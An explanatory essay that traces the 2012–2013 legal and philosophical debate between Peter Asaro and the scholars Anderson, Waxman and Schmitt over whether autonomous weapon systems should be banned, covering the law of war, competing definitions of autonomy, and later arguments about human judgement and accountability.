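# Peter Asaro and the legal scholars who oppose a ban on autonomous weapons

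## Who disagreed with whom, and the law they argued about

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have had a few of these for many years, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles faster than a human crew could react. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva under a 1980 UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to discuss what to do about more advanced ones. Some states and campaigners want a treaty banning autonomous weapon systems as a class. Others think the existing law of war can deal with them and that a ban would be useless or even harmful.

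Much of that argument was written before the diplomats met. A philosopher who favoured a ban and three law professors who opposed one wrote a good part of it between April 2012 and April 2013.

Peter Asaro is a philosopher at the New School in New York. He has a doctorate in the history and philosophy of science and a master's degree in computer science, and has worked on neural networks and robot vision. In September 2009 he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an unofficial group of academics, with Jürgen Altmann, Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow. In its mission statement, the committee urged governments to start discussing a ban on autonomous weapons and said that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people".

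Kenneth Anderson is a professor of international law at American University in Washington. Matthew Waxman, who writes with him on this subject, teaches law at Columbia and previously held senior posts at the State Department, the Pentagon and the National Security Council. Michael Schmitt chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College when he joined the debate, though his article carries a note that the views are his own and not the government's. All three oppose a ban, but none is against rules. Anderson and Waxman want governments to work out shared standards as the technology develops, and Schmitt accepts that some conceivable systems would be illegal.

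### The order of the texts

Anderson and Waxman (2012) made their case first, in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, an essay that circulated as a draft dated 5 April 2012. The international-law blog Opinio Juris (2012) carried a post about it under the same title on 1 May. Anderson and Waxman told the US government that autonomous weapons would inevitably arrive, but in small steps, and called prohibitory treaties "unworkable as well as ethically questionable".

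Asaro (2012) replied within months with *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, in the Summer 2012 issue of the *International Review of the Red Cross*. He first argues for a ban from human rights and the law of war, then devotes about a quarter of the article to Anderson and Waxman, quoting them and disputing their premises one at a time. This is the only certain case in the exchange where one of the four answers another at length and by name.

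On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and a clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" and argued that such machines would lack the human qualities needed to obey the law of war. Two days later the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its first policy on autonomy in weapons, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (2017), Anderson and Waxman dated the start of the high-profile public debate to that month, although their own exchange with Asaro came earlier.

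Schmitt's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* followed in February 2013. The critics are Human Rights Watch, and Schmitt (2013) goes through their *Losing Humanity* claim by claim. He cites Anderson and Waxman in a footnote among other writings on the legality of these weapons. The article is not aimed at Asaro, and rebutting Human Rights Watch does not necessarily rebut him. Human Rights Watch relied heavily on what machines would be unable to do, while Asaro's central claim is that a person must decide even if the machine would do better. That same year, Schmitt and a military lawyer, Jeffrey Thurnher, reworked part of the article into a longer one, *Out of the loop* (2013).

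In April 2013 Anderson and Waxman published an expanded version of their essay, *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, through the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford. They argue against Human Rights Watch and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in the text, but do not answer Asaro by name. They cite Schmitt and Asaro only in the notes. For Asaro, they cite two older papers, one on designing interfaces for the remote operators of weapons and one on whether a robot war could be just, but not his 2012 article.

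One new passage in the 2013 paper reads as if they were answering a critic. Asaro had called it "quite pernicious" to insist that autonomous weapons are inevitable. They still call incremental automation inevitable, but add that this is not "a veiled threat in the guise of a prediction". However, they repeat almost word for word a sentence that Asaro had quoted and contested, which says that the moral objection rests on a principle one either accepts or does not. Soon afterwards, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2013), a post for the site Lawfare, they argued against the new international campaign for a ban and Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert who had proposed a moratorium.

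Asaro's next relevant contribution is "Jus nascendi, Robotic Weapons and the Martens Clause", a chapter in Edward Elgar's 2016 collection *Robot Law*. Schmitt had judged the Martens Clause very unlikely to matter, so the chapter's subject bears on Schmitt's argument, but no text has come to light in which Asaro answers Schmitt directly. Asaro (2025), in *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee*, still told diplomats at the UN that human dignity forbids leaving the decision to kill to a machine.

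### The law

The dispute involves two bodies of law, international humanitarian law and human rights law. International humanitarian law, also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties fight once a conflict has begun. Human rights law protects individuals against states at all times, and includes the rights to life and to due process. In war, a soldier may generally shoot an enemy soldier for being one, even if he isn't threatening anybody at that moment, whereas a police officer needs a present reason specific to the person, ordinarily a threat to somebody's life.

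Asaro argues that a human decision before each killing is implicit in humanitarian law and also follows from the rights to life and due process, so the same principle would bind police forces, border guards and prison staff. Schmitt argues only from humanitarian law, as one would expect in a reply to a report about battlefield weapons.

Most of the relevant humanitarian law is in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements them. The United States never joined the Protocol, but it is still bound by those rules that have become customary law, which obliges states through general practice whether or not they have signed a treaty. Schmitt holds that most of the rules at issue here are customary law.

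The first of these rules, distinction, requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, so a uniform alone does not determine who may be attacked. In case of doubt, the attacker must treat a person as a civilian. Schmitt explains that the doubt has to be enough to make a reasonable attacker hesitate.

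Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. The attacker must not go ahead if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage expected from the attack. The rule depends on what the attacker expected beforehand, not on the result. In Schmitt's example, an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths and the strike kills fifteen. This does not violate the rule if five deaths would not have been excessive. Destroying a command post gives a greater military advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat, so the same five deaths might be acceptable early on and excessive later. Anderson and Waxman call the comparison one of "apples and oranges" and concede that no accepted formula exists.

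Lawyers also distinguish weapons that are unlawful per se, meaning illegal however they are used, from lawful weapons used unlawfully. A rifle is lawful, but shooting a civilian with it is a crime. Biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy troops. A weapon is unlawful per se if, among other things, nobody can direct it at a specific military target, or if it causes combatants suffering that serves no military purpose. Schmitt's main complaint about Human Rights Watch is that it conflated unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of weapons.

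A weapons review addresses whether a weapon is unlawful per se. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Schmitt says that states outside the Protocol must at least review a new weapon before using it. American policy calls for two reviews of autonomous systems, one before formal development and another before fielding. A review can stop a weapon. Anderson and Waxman report that Pentagon lawyers rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s. But a review covers only a weapon's normal or expected use, and it generally excludes proportionality, because that depends on the circumstances of each attack. Asaro adds that an already approved weapon needs a new review if its owner hands the targeting or firing over to a computer, since that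 makes it a new means or method of warfare.

The last piece of law is the Martens clause, named after a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. It first appeared in the preamble to one of that conference's treaties, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (2017) traces versions of it through the Geneva Conventions and both 1977 protocols. Under the clause, people in cases that no treaty covers are still protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Experts dispute how much legal force it has. Human Rights Watch, which devoted a separate report to the clause, treats it as a baseline of protection and a test that new weapons must undergo. Schmitt reads it as a failsafe for gaps in the law, and thinks treaties and custom have filled nearly all of them.

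### What counts as autonomous

Asaro and the Pentagon define the thing differently, and in a few cases the difference decides what a ban would catch.

The more precise of Asaro's definitions covers any automated system that can start lethal force without "the specific, conscious, and deliberate decision" of a human operator, controller or supervisor. He applies it to the six steps of an attack, which the US Air Force calls the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A machine may do the finding and tracking, but it becomes an autonomous weapon system when it carries out the target or engage step independently of direct human control.

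Under the Pentagon's Directive, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can "select and engage targets" with no further action by a human operator. It classes weapons as semi-autonomous if they are intended to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

People in the field often describe this in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has chosen. With a human on the loop, the machine chooses and attacks while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. Schmitt matches these to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous, human-supervised autonomous and fully autonomous systems. The Pentagon therefore counts a weapon as autonomous even if a person can veto its attacks. Such a weapon is also autonomous under Asaro's sharper wording, because failing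 to press a stop button is hardly a specific and deliberate decision to kill.

Asaro also doubts that having a human in the loop is always enough. A badly trained person who has to approve a stream of targets one by one, with no time to think, "may be no better than an automaton". He argues that the decision-maker needs time, training, information and accountability. His opponents Anderson and Waxman similarly warn that a system that looks merely automated may turn out to be autonomous in effect if its operators cannot realistically do their jobs.

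A Predator drone is clearly not autonomous under either definition, because a remote crew picks the target and fires, even though the drone can fly itself between points on a map. But Asaro points out that the parts of an autonomous weapon system need not be in one machine. If a computer used a surveillance drone's pictures to order a strike by another weapon, with no person involved, the drone, computer and weapon together would count as an autonomous weapon system.

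The Phalanx, a gun that defends warships at close range, is harder to classify. Its crew can set it to detect incoming missiles by features such as speed and altitude and to fire on them automatically. It selects and engages targets in the Directive's plain sense, so Anderson and Waxman list it among the autonomous weapon systems that already exist. Schmitt puts it with the "automatic" defences that Human Rights Watch had left out of its report, although he counts the larger Aegis and Patriot missile defences as human-supervised autonomous systems. The Directive permits supervised systems to defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided they do not select humans as targets. Under Asaro's wording the Phalanx also looks autonomous, since nobody decides on each shot. But Asaro calls automatic defences precursors, and lists missile defence among the borderline cases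 that a treaty might cover or exempt. He and Schmitt can both write that the disputed weapons do not exist yet because they mean something more capable than the Phalanx.

With an ordinary fire-and-forget missile, the pilot identifies a target, the missile locks on, and after launch it attacks with no further human involvement. Schmitt classes it as semi-autonomous, and Asaro's definition should also allow it, because a person has made a specific decision about that target. Asaro does mention "certain guided missiles" among the precursors, which would fit missiles that look for a target after launch. If the pilot instead chooses a group, such as a column of vehicles, and the missile chooses which vehicle to hit, the Pentagon still classes the missile as semi-autonomous, but it is doubtful whether choosing the column is enough for Asaro, who wants a human decision about the lives at stake in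 each use of force.

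## Whether the existing law of war is enough

Human Rights Watch claims that fully autonomous weapons could never obey the law of war. Schmitt replies that if this were true, customary law would already forbid the weapons and nobody would need a new treaty. This is a good answer to Human Rights Watch but a much weaker one to Asaro, whose objection does not depend on machines making mistakes. Asaro also claims, however, that existing law already contains his principle, so he and Schmitt disagree about what that law requires.

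### The two tracks

Schmitt says the law of war distinguishes weapons that are unlawful per se from the unlawful use of lawful weapons. He applies the tests for both and finds that a weapon does not fail any of them merely because it is autonomous.

One of the oldest rules about weapons themselves forbids injuries to combatants that serve no military purpose. The rule concerns what a weapon does to a person's body, and a bullet does the same damage whether a person or a machine aimed it. If an autonomous aircraft carried an illegal bomb, such as one with fragments that surgeons would struggle to find, the two together would be unlawful because of the bomb.

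A weapon is also unlawful per se if nobody can direct it at a specific military target. This rule is in Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, which Anderson and Waxman's Hoover paper misnumbers as Article 54. Schmitt compares autonomous weapons with the Scud, the inaccurate missile that Iraq used in the Gulf War of 1990–91. Iraq broke the law by launching Scuds towards cities, but the missile was lawful because Iraq could also fire it at troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may be lawful if its owner uses it only where there are no civilians, such as against tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping lanes. Schmitt adds that the owner must be able to confine the weapon to such places, and that a weapon meant for killing people in cities is unlawful per se if it cannot tell civilians from combatants.

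The law of war also prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can control, such as a contagious disease. Critics sometimes call autonomous weapons uncontrollable, but Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that this rule is about a weapon's effects. It does not require anyone to be able to predict every decision a machine makes.

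These tests are easy to pass, because a weapon needs only one kind of place where an army could use it lawfully and intends to. It can therefore pass all of them and still be illegal to use in most of the places where people fight, so much of the regulation has to come from the rules on how weapons are used.

Under the rule of distinction, an attacker in real doubt must treat a person as a civilian. Schmitt imagines software that uses sensor data to estimate the likelihood that someone is a lawful target. The estimate would fall if the sensors detected a child and rise if the person fired a weapon. Human operators would set the level of doubt at which the machine must not fire. If they set it unreasonably, they would be launching an indiscriminate attack. Schmitt admits that setting this level will be difficult, because a reasonable soldier tolerates more doubt in heavy fighting than in a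 quiet district.

Judging proportionality requires estimates of civilian harm and military advantage. Armed forces already have a procedure for estimating the harm, based on the blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the probability that civilians are inside, and Schmitt sees no reason why a machine could not run it. He thinks machines are unlikely to judge military advantage well in the near future, so he proposes that a person set a very conservative limit beforehand on the civilian harm allowed, for example, for destroying one tank. The machine could then adjust the limit by rule, such as by raising it when it finds a concentration of tanks.

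Schmitt puts most emphasis on the duty to take precautions in attack, which he says Human Rights Watch inexplicably left out. When several available weapons would gain the same military advantage, the attacker must choose the one likely to harm civilians least. The law therefore already forbids using an autonomous weapon if one under human control would gain that advantage with less harm to civilians and without serious risk to its operator. A commander may also have to send a surveillance drone ahead, if feasible, to improve the identification of targets. Critics who describe a legal vacuum ignore these restrictions, though Schmitt concedes that they are flexible because the attacker judges what is feasible.

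### Settings and hard rules

Anderson and Waxman reach much the same result by considering where a weapon is used. The same machine might be unlawful among infantry in a town and lawful against a submarine, and they think it a mistake to start the legal analysis with the town. They accept that engineers are a long way from software that could judge proportionality among crowds of civilians, but say early systems will not need it. Responsible governments could program them with hard rules, such as requiring the weapon to hold fire or refer the decision to a human operator if it detects anyone within a set radius of the target. These rules would be stricter than the law, so nobody would have to settle whether software can judge proportionality.

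Forbidding autonomous weapons to fire near people is a good answer for weapons that attack other machines. But it leaves out the cases people are arguing about, because a weapon under that rule would be useless for attacking soldiers. The rule also depends on the weapon's sensors detecting anyone nearby, such as a family behind a wall.

Crootof (2015) argues in *The Killer Robots Are Here* that lawful autonomous weapons are already in service. Her best example is the Israeli Harpy, which loiters over an area and attacks radars that match its programming. Its operator doesn't know which radars it will hit. Crootof says a commander can take responsibility for proportionality in advance if the area is familiar and little time passes between launch and attack.

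Crootof also finds a weakness in the argument that autonomous weapons can be used lawfully on battlefields without civilians. The law protects wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians, and such soldiers are likely to be wherever there is fighting. A weapon used in the desert might encounter no civilians but could still attack a crewman crawling out of a burning tank. She thinks critics who want to show that autonomous weapons are unlawful per se should base their argument on the danger to the wounded, although even this would apply only to weapons that target people.

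### Asaro's reading of the rules

The lawyers treat distinction as a task that a weapon can perform well or badly. Asaro denies that it is a rule by which a sufficiently complex test could sort everybody into civilians and combatants. He contrasts the law of war with chess, where a program can determine whether a move is legal without interpreting the rules. Soldiers have to interpret the law each time they apply it, often choosing between conflicting interpretations and relying on information whose quality can vary from day to day.

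Asaro argues that the drafters of the law of war wrote it for human beings and assumed that human beings would apply it. In his view, it imposes a duty to deliberate about the loss of life and property that each course of action may cause, and no calculation can replace that deliberation. If he is right, using a machine that always picks the correct target would still not fulfil the duty, much as a judge who signs verdicts without reading them has not judged anybody, even if the verdicts are correct. He adds that commanders may pass their authority only to other responsible people, whom they must supervise.

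Crootof answers Asaro directly, under the heading "The Nonexistent Nondelegation Principle". She points out that no treaty requires a human to make a considered decision before each killing. States have also used automated weapons for years, and critics have seldom objected on this ground, so in her view any customary rule would allow delegating that decision. She concludes that Asaro has mistaken a moral claim, or a proposal for new law, for existing law.

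She is right about the treaties, but her evidence from practice is weaker because most of the systems she lists attack missiles, radars or vehicles. The South Korean sentry guns on her list can fire at people by themselves, but she notes that their operators reportedly keep them in a mode that leaves the decision to a human. Other governments tolerate the Harpy, but they might not accept a machine that picks out individual people to shoot.

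Some lawyers come closer to Asaro's position. Crootof discusses a 2014 working paper in which Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue that an obligation to exercise discretion in warfare makes autonomous weapons unlawful. They also ask whether such weapons would deprive soldiers of the chance to surrender, though they acknowledge that current law does not oblige an attacker to offer that chance.

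The philosopher Nathan Wood has recently restated the case against all these objections in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2026). He argues that distinction binds belligerents, not their equipment. Nobody expects a rifle to tell a soldier from a civilian. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence, and Wood holds that only agents can act, while an autonomous weapon merely carries out a process that somebody started. He also notes that soldiers have to express their intention to surrender clearly, for instance by raising their hands or showing a white flag, and says that some existing systems can recognise such signs.

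Wood and Asaro agree that the machine is not an agent and that the duty to distinguish stays with people, but they disagree about when people have to perform it. Wood thinks a commander does so at launch, by judging what this weapon is likely to do in this place. Asaro requires a human decision about the lives at stake in "each and every use of force". A gunner who shells a trench meets both requirements. If a loitering weapon destroys six vehicles in an afternoon, however, Wood can treat the launch as the decision that matters, while Asaro would want a separate human decision for each vehicle. The treaties contain no rule on how long one decision may last or how many targets it may cover, so it is hard to derive Asaro's answer from them without a further moral premise, such as the rights to life and due process, to which he also appeals.

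### The digger and the submarine

In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published guidance on when civilians take a direct part in hostilities and so lose their protection from attack. Asaro uses this guidance as his main evidence that distinguishing lawful targets from protected civilians is not a matter of sorting people into categories. An act counts as direct participation only if it passes three tests: threshold of harm, direct causation and belligerent nexus. Asaro summarises the tests without applying them to a case. One possible case is a person digging beside a road half an hour before a military convoy is due to pass.

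The digging reaches the threshold of harm only if it is likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy things that the law protects from attack. Burying a bomb would reach that threshold, but from the air it may look the same as clearing a drain, which would not.

Direct causation requires that the harm follow from the act in one causal step, or that the act be an integral part of a coordinated operation that causes the harm in one step. Someone who lays a bomb meets this test. It is less clear whether a labourer meets it if he digs the hole for pay and goes home before anyone brings the explosives.

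Belligerent nexus means that the act's purpose must be to harm one party to the conflict in support of another. A villager who mines the road to kill a rival family has no such purpose. The villager is a murderer but still a civilian, so soldiers may not attack them as a participant in the war.

Whoever decides whether to attack needs to know things a camera alone cannot show, such as whether farmers clear their drains at this time of year, who controls the village, and whether anybody outside the army knows about the convoy. Asaro is surely right that this judgement is nothing like recognising a tank.

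A machine's uncertainty about who is taking part in hostilities doesn't show that the law is inadequate. A human drone crew may be just as unsure, and if so the law requires them to hold their fire. Wood concedes that it is hard to detect people who are laying roadside bombs, acting as lookouts or directing mortar fire by telephone. He suggests that a cautious program would treat all such people as civilians until it had conclusive evidence. In many other cases, he thinks, the machine need only see whether people are armed and where they are pointing their weapons. That is not always enough, because under the Red Cross guidance a civilian who shoots in self-defence against unlawful violence is not taking part in the hostilities. A machine that followed Wood's cautious rule would often have to let someone plant a bomb. This is a military disadvantage and may tempt armies to loosen the rule,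 but the existing law clearly requires them to hold fire when in doubt.

Asaro's argument is weaker for an attack on a submarine in deep water, one of Anderson and Waxman's examples. Few if any civilians are nearby, so the machine doesn't need to judge intentions or apply the three tests. It might still mistake one vessel for another, but engineers can test how well it recognizes them. Asaro could still object that nobody has deliberated about the crew, but a captain who identifies the submarine before firing a homing torpedo at it has done so. The objection is stronger against a type of sea mine that Crootof describes, which waits on its own and releases a torpedo at a passing ship that the mine's owner has never seen.

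Wood gives a more difficult case, in which an enemy command centre in a city has five to ten civilians inside and is important enough that proportionality would allow twenty civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill all the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that the law would require the attacker to use the drone, since it does less harm. He answers the objection that the drone would be aiming at the cleaners by saying that the commander is attacking the command centre with either weapon.

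This goes further than Schmitt, who says that an autonomous weapon must treat anyone it cannot satisfactorily identify as a civilian. Wood also stipulates that the drone recognises uniforms very reliably. If it does, the duty to take precautions would seem to require its owner to make it shoot only at people in uniform and ignore what they are holding. That two opponents of a ban can read the same rule so differently supports Asaro's point about how much interpretation the rules need. But neither reading implies that a human has to do the interpreting at the moment of firing.

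### Behaviour that nobody can foresee

Article 36 obliges a state to check in advance whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful. Asaro doubts that reviewers can do this for a complex system when they cannot foresee how it will act in ambiguous or unexpected situations. Anderson and colleagues concede that, with some software, people may be unable to predict fully what a system will do, to follow its reasoning at the time or to reconstruct it afterwards. But they reply that soldiers seldom understand how their present equipment works either, and can use it because they know roughly what it can and cannot do.

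Wood also addresses a stronger worry, that unpredictability may make the use of some autonomous weapons inherently indiscriminate, for which he cites a 2022 paper by Alexander Blanchard and Mariarosaria Taddeo. He answers that a system only has to be predictable enough for a particular mission, and that the law will allow fewer missions for less predictable systems.

That works if somebody knows how unpredictable the system is. A navy can fire a torpedo on a test range many times and count the misses. It is much harder to test a machine for a town where the enemy will try to fool its sensors in ways the testers did not imagine. The Pentagon's directive requires tests under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions, but the results only hold for battlefields that resemble the tests. Crootof argues that if a weapon is to roam for a long time or enter unknown territory, its commander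 cannot reasonably vouch in advance that its attacks will be proportionate. She judged in 2015 that such missions would be unlawful with the systems of the day. Although she rejects the legal case for a ban, she therefore finds that existing law forbids a large part of what the campaigners fear, but it does not specify how much testing a reviewer should require.

### The Martens clause

In a 2016 chapter, Asaro uses the Martens clause, which appeals to humanity and public conscience, as a ground for making new law. The chapter's title includes the term *jus nascendi*, roughly law that is coming into being. Asaro distinguishes public conscience from public opinion because conscience includes a sense of duty, but he thinks opinion research can help show which way it leans.

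How much the Martens Clause supports Asaro's case depends on how one reads it. Robert Sparrow, another founder of Asaro's committee, described three readings on the ICRC's law blog. On the narrow reading, which powerful states tend to prefer, the clause only confirms that customary law still applies. A moderate reading lets lawyers use it to interpret existing treaties. On the broad reading, humanity and public conscience are themselves sources of law and could prohibit a weapon that no treaty mentions. Human Rights Watch needs something like the broad reading to argue that the clause already counts against autonomous weapons. A weaker reading is enough for Asaro if he uses the clause only as a reason to negotiate a treaty.

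Schmitt argues that existing law leaves almost no gaps for the Martens Clause to fill. He cites the treaties on incendiary weapons, air-delivered mines and cluster munitions, which limit what an autonomous system may carry, and the general rules on weapons and targeting. But those treaties regulate munitions and their effects, and none of them settles who or what may decide to fire. Supporters and opponents of a ban disagree about whether this omission is a gap in the law or permits a machine to make that decision.

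The same silence is a problem for Asaro, who argued in 2012 that the law of war already implies a human decision. The clause has a gap to fill only if the law was less clear than he said. On the moderate reading, though, the clause could support his interpretation of the older rules. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay on the website of Asaro's own committee, ICRAC, is more candid. It urges campaigners to declare human control as a new principle, consistent with existing law but not necessarily derivable from it.

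Crootof adds that lawyers usually use the clause to support other arguments and that it is weak by itself. She also notes that nobody had invoked it against the autonomous weapons already in service. She is unimpressed by the polling, too. In a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 68 per cent of the Americans who had an opinion opposed fully autonomous weapons. Carpenter had described weapons that make their own targeting and firing decisions "without a human in the loop", and Crootof suspects that people pictured machines under no restraint. The survey did not measure how many would object to a weapon with preset limits on where and at what it may fire.

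Other polls have had similar results. A February 2017 Ipsos poll found that three in ten Americans supported using autonomous weapons, and Sparrow reports that most surveys have found people deeply disturbed by the prospect. But he doubts that such results can establish what public conscience dictates. The relevant public is the whole world, which nobody knows how to poll reliably. Answers change with the wording of the question, few people know much about the weapons, and opinion can shift quickly. His doubts carry some weight because he has argued elsewhere that autonomous weapons would violate the rights of combatants, and taking the polls at face value would help his case. He would look for public conscience in the conclusions of a long, open debate among as many kinds of people as possible, and he considers his own arguments only a small contribution to it.

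## Whether a human must decide even if machines do better

Suppose engineers built a weapon that attacked civilians by mistake less often than soldiers do. Anderson and Waxman would see this as a reason to use it, while Asaro would still object. Unlike objections about a machine's mistakes, his does not weaken as the machine improves, so it matters whether his argument is sound.

### Asaro's argument

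Asaro does not number his steps, but his argument comes to this:

1. Killing a person is lawful only if it is not arbitrary.
2. The rights to life and due process entitle people to have human reason question both the rules that permit their killing and how those rules apply to them.
3. Authority to kill can pass only from one responsible agent to another.
4. A machine is not a responsible agent.
5. So nobody may hand a machine the decision to kill, however accurate it is.

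Hardly anyone disputes the first step. The second comes from the courts, where judges, lawyers, witnesses and juries work out whether an abstract rule fits a particular case. Asaro describes due process as essentially the right to question the rules and to appeal to human understanding. He thinks replacing these people with software would destroy that right even if the software made fewer mistakes, and that "no measure of performance that such a system could reach" would justify doing so. The third step relies on the military chain of command, in which a responsible human at each level holds authority and answers for its use.

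Asaro considers a human presence necessary but not sufficient, and he calls it unethical to design a system that deprives its operators of the time, training or information they need. If an army rushes its operators until they do no better than a machine, that does not show that a machine should replace them.

None of the five steps in this argument uses the word "dignity", though people often call it an argument from human dignity. The word appears in the conclusion of the 2012 article, in a list with morality, justice and law, and Asaro's argument doesn't depend on it.

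### The case for judging by results

Anderson and Waxman say that the moral objection rests on a principle one "either accepts or does not accept". Their rival principle is that any weapon that selects and fires at targets must be able to meet the requirements of the law of war, and that it does not matter morally whether the "package" is a machine or a human. In their view, the law exists to protect people, and the virtue of soldiers is only a means to that end. Soldiers shoot the wrong people out of fear, panic or revenge, while a machine has no life of its own to protect. They also expect that people used to driverless cars and robot surgeons may come to think it wrong not to use a safer machine in war.

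The law professor Kevin Jon Heller argued in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and thinks calmly, whereas psychologists have found that bias, fear and exhaustion badly distort people's decisions. In his reply to his own critics, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), he says that an army may use an autonomous weapon in a particular kind of fighting only if the weapon complies with the law of war there at least as well as soldiers would, and that the state must prove that it does. He thinks machines may soon pass this test in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. He is optimistic partly because a machine can be trained on far more situations than a recruit can, and no army can expose recruits to a realistic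 fear of death.

Heller's moral point is that anyone who would ban a weapon that kills fewer civilians has to accept the additional deaths for the sake of a principle.

But the evidence that machines do better is thin. Schwarz and Renic, two members of Asaro's committee who replied to Heller, traced some of his figures to their sources. A 94.78 per cent accuracy rate for recognising objects came from a company's own material, and a rate of "nearly 95%" for detecting weapons came from a promotional video for a product meant to find concealed guns in shopping malls and hotels. Image recognition has improved since, but neither figure came from a test in anything like battlefield conditions.

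There is also little to compare the machines with. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, points out that statistics on soldiers' targeting errors are lacking. Heller replies that psychologists have found ways to study such decisions and that armies have extensive data on how accurately soldiers shoot. But data on shooting accuracy don't show how often soldiers attack the wrong people, and a state would have to find that out about its own soldiers before it could pass Heller's test. This makes the test hard to use at present, but it doesn't support Asaro's position, because he would oppose letting machines decide even if the state had perfect figures.

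### Courts and battlefields

Asaro says his principle is implicit in the law of war and in the structure of law and due process, and is not just a moral intuition. The claim about the law of war is weak for the reasons Crootof gave, and the law's drafters may have assumed human combatants simply because there was no other kind. Asaro's case therefore depends largely on his argument about due process.

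Due process does not carry over well from courts to war. A defendant hears the charge, answers it and can appeal, but a pilot may lawfully bomb an enemy soldier asleep in his barracks without charge, warning or appeal. If the right to life required anything like a trial, the pilot would violate it as much as a machine would, but Asaro does not claim that all killing in war is illegal.

Even campaigners for a treaty read the law in a way that weakens Asaro's argument here. According to Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), the UN committee that interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights counts a lack of due process as one thing that makes a killing arbitrary, but in armed conflict, distinction and proportionality can determine what is arbitrary. In war, then, the first step of Asaro's argument depends on these two rules, which his opponents think a machine could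 satisfy.

Asaro's argument is much stronger for policing, where lethal force is a last resort and a suspect can explain himself, calm down or give up. The use of force is lawful partly because an officer can listen to him. Human Rights Watch adds that people confronted by a machine might not know how to behave, and that the machine might mistake their fear for a threat.

People in war may still have a weaker protection than due process, which is the chance that a soldier will spare someone the law allows him to kill. For example, the law may allow a soldier to shoot a boy whom a militia has forced to carry a rifle, but the soldier can choose not to. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) warn that machines that strictly complied with the law of war could be incompatible with its humanitarian ethos. If soldiers often kill fewer people than the law allows, replacing them with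 such machines could make war crueller even if the machines never broke the law.

Heller counts Asaro among those who argue from compassion, and replies that sparing people who can lawfully be killed has unintended consequences that are more likely to make war less humane, and that soldiers who feel compassion also feel anger and fear. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. An army could also program its machines to be more restrained than the law requires, but no programmer will anticipate every case in which a decent person would hold fire.

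The steps about delegation face a different objection from Heller, who argues that an autonomous weapon does not decide anything in the human sense, because people determine what kinds of targets it will attack. On that view, a commander who launches one has delegated no more than a gunner who fires a shell. Asaro's argument seems to require a machine that is enough of a decision-maker to be given authority but not enough of one to hold it.

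Schwarz and Renic say critics need not believe that a machine decides as a human does, only that it takes over a role that used to require human judgement. They argue that when someone programs a weapon without knowing exactly what it will attack, neither the programmer nor anyone else has made the decision to kill that a soldier makes at the moment of firing.

Heller's counterexample is reconnaissance by fire, in which soldiers shoot into an area without knowing whom they may hit. Schwarz and Renic reply that these soldiers still understand what it means to kill a human being. Even if they do, Asaro also wants an informed decision about the particular lives at stake, and soldiers firing into a treeline cannot make one. His principle would therefore rule out some of what human soldiers already do, so it looks more like a proposal to reform the law than a description of it.

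Asaro gives reasons for his principle, so Anderson and Waxman are wrong to say that his argument ends with stating it. His reasons are good in the case of policing but fall short for attacks on combatants, where he needs a further moral premise about what people owe to those they kill. His opponents also need a moral premise, because the view that only performance matters is itself a principle that one either accepts or does not.

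### Who answers for a mistake

Asaro also wants a human to decide because humans can stand trial. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. A machine has neither, and its commander may truthfully say that he did not foresee what it would do. Asaro fears that this would shield commanders from responsibility for what would otherwise be war crimes.

Anderson and Waxman reply that trials are only one way to enforce the law of war, and that the law protects people best when it binds a whole side through that side's planning, rules of engagement and weapons reviews. They would rather adapt this collective responsibility than give up real reductions in harm so that there is always an individual to blame. Some individuals would remain liable, such as an officer who made a grossly improper decision to use a system. Programmers' choices would also leave a record in the code, unlike a soldier's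 reasons for firing, which exist only in his head.

Crootof adds that a weapon's legality has never depended on whether somebody can be held accountable for what it does. In 1988 an American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. Crootof says the ship's Aegis defence system may have played a part, yet the United States and several other countries still use Aegis, and nobody argues that using it is unlawful in itself.

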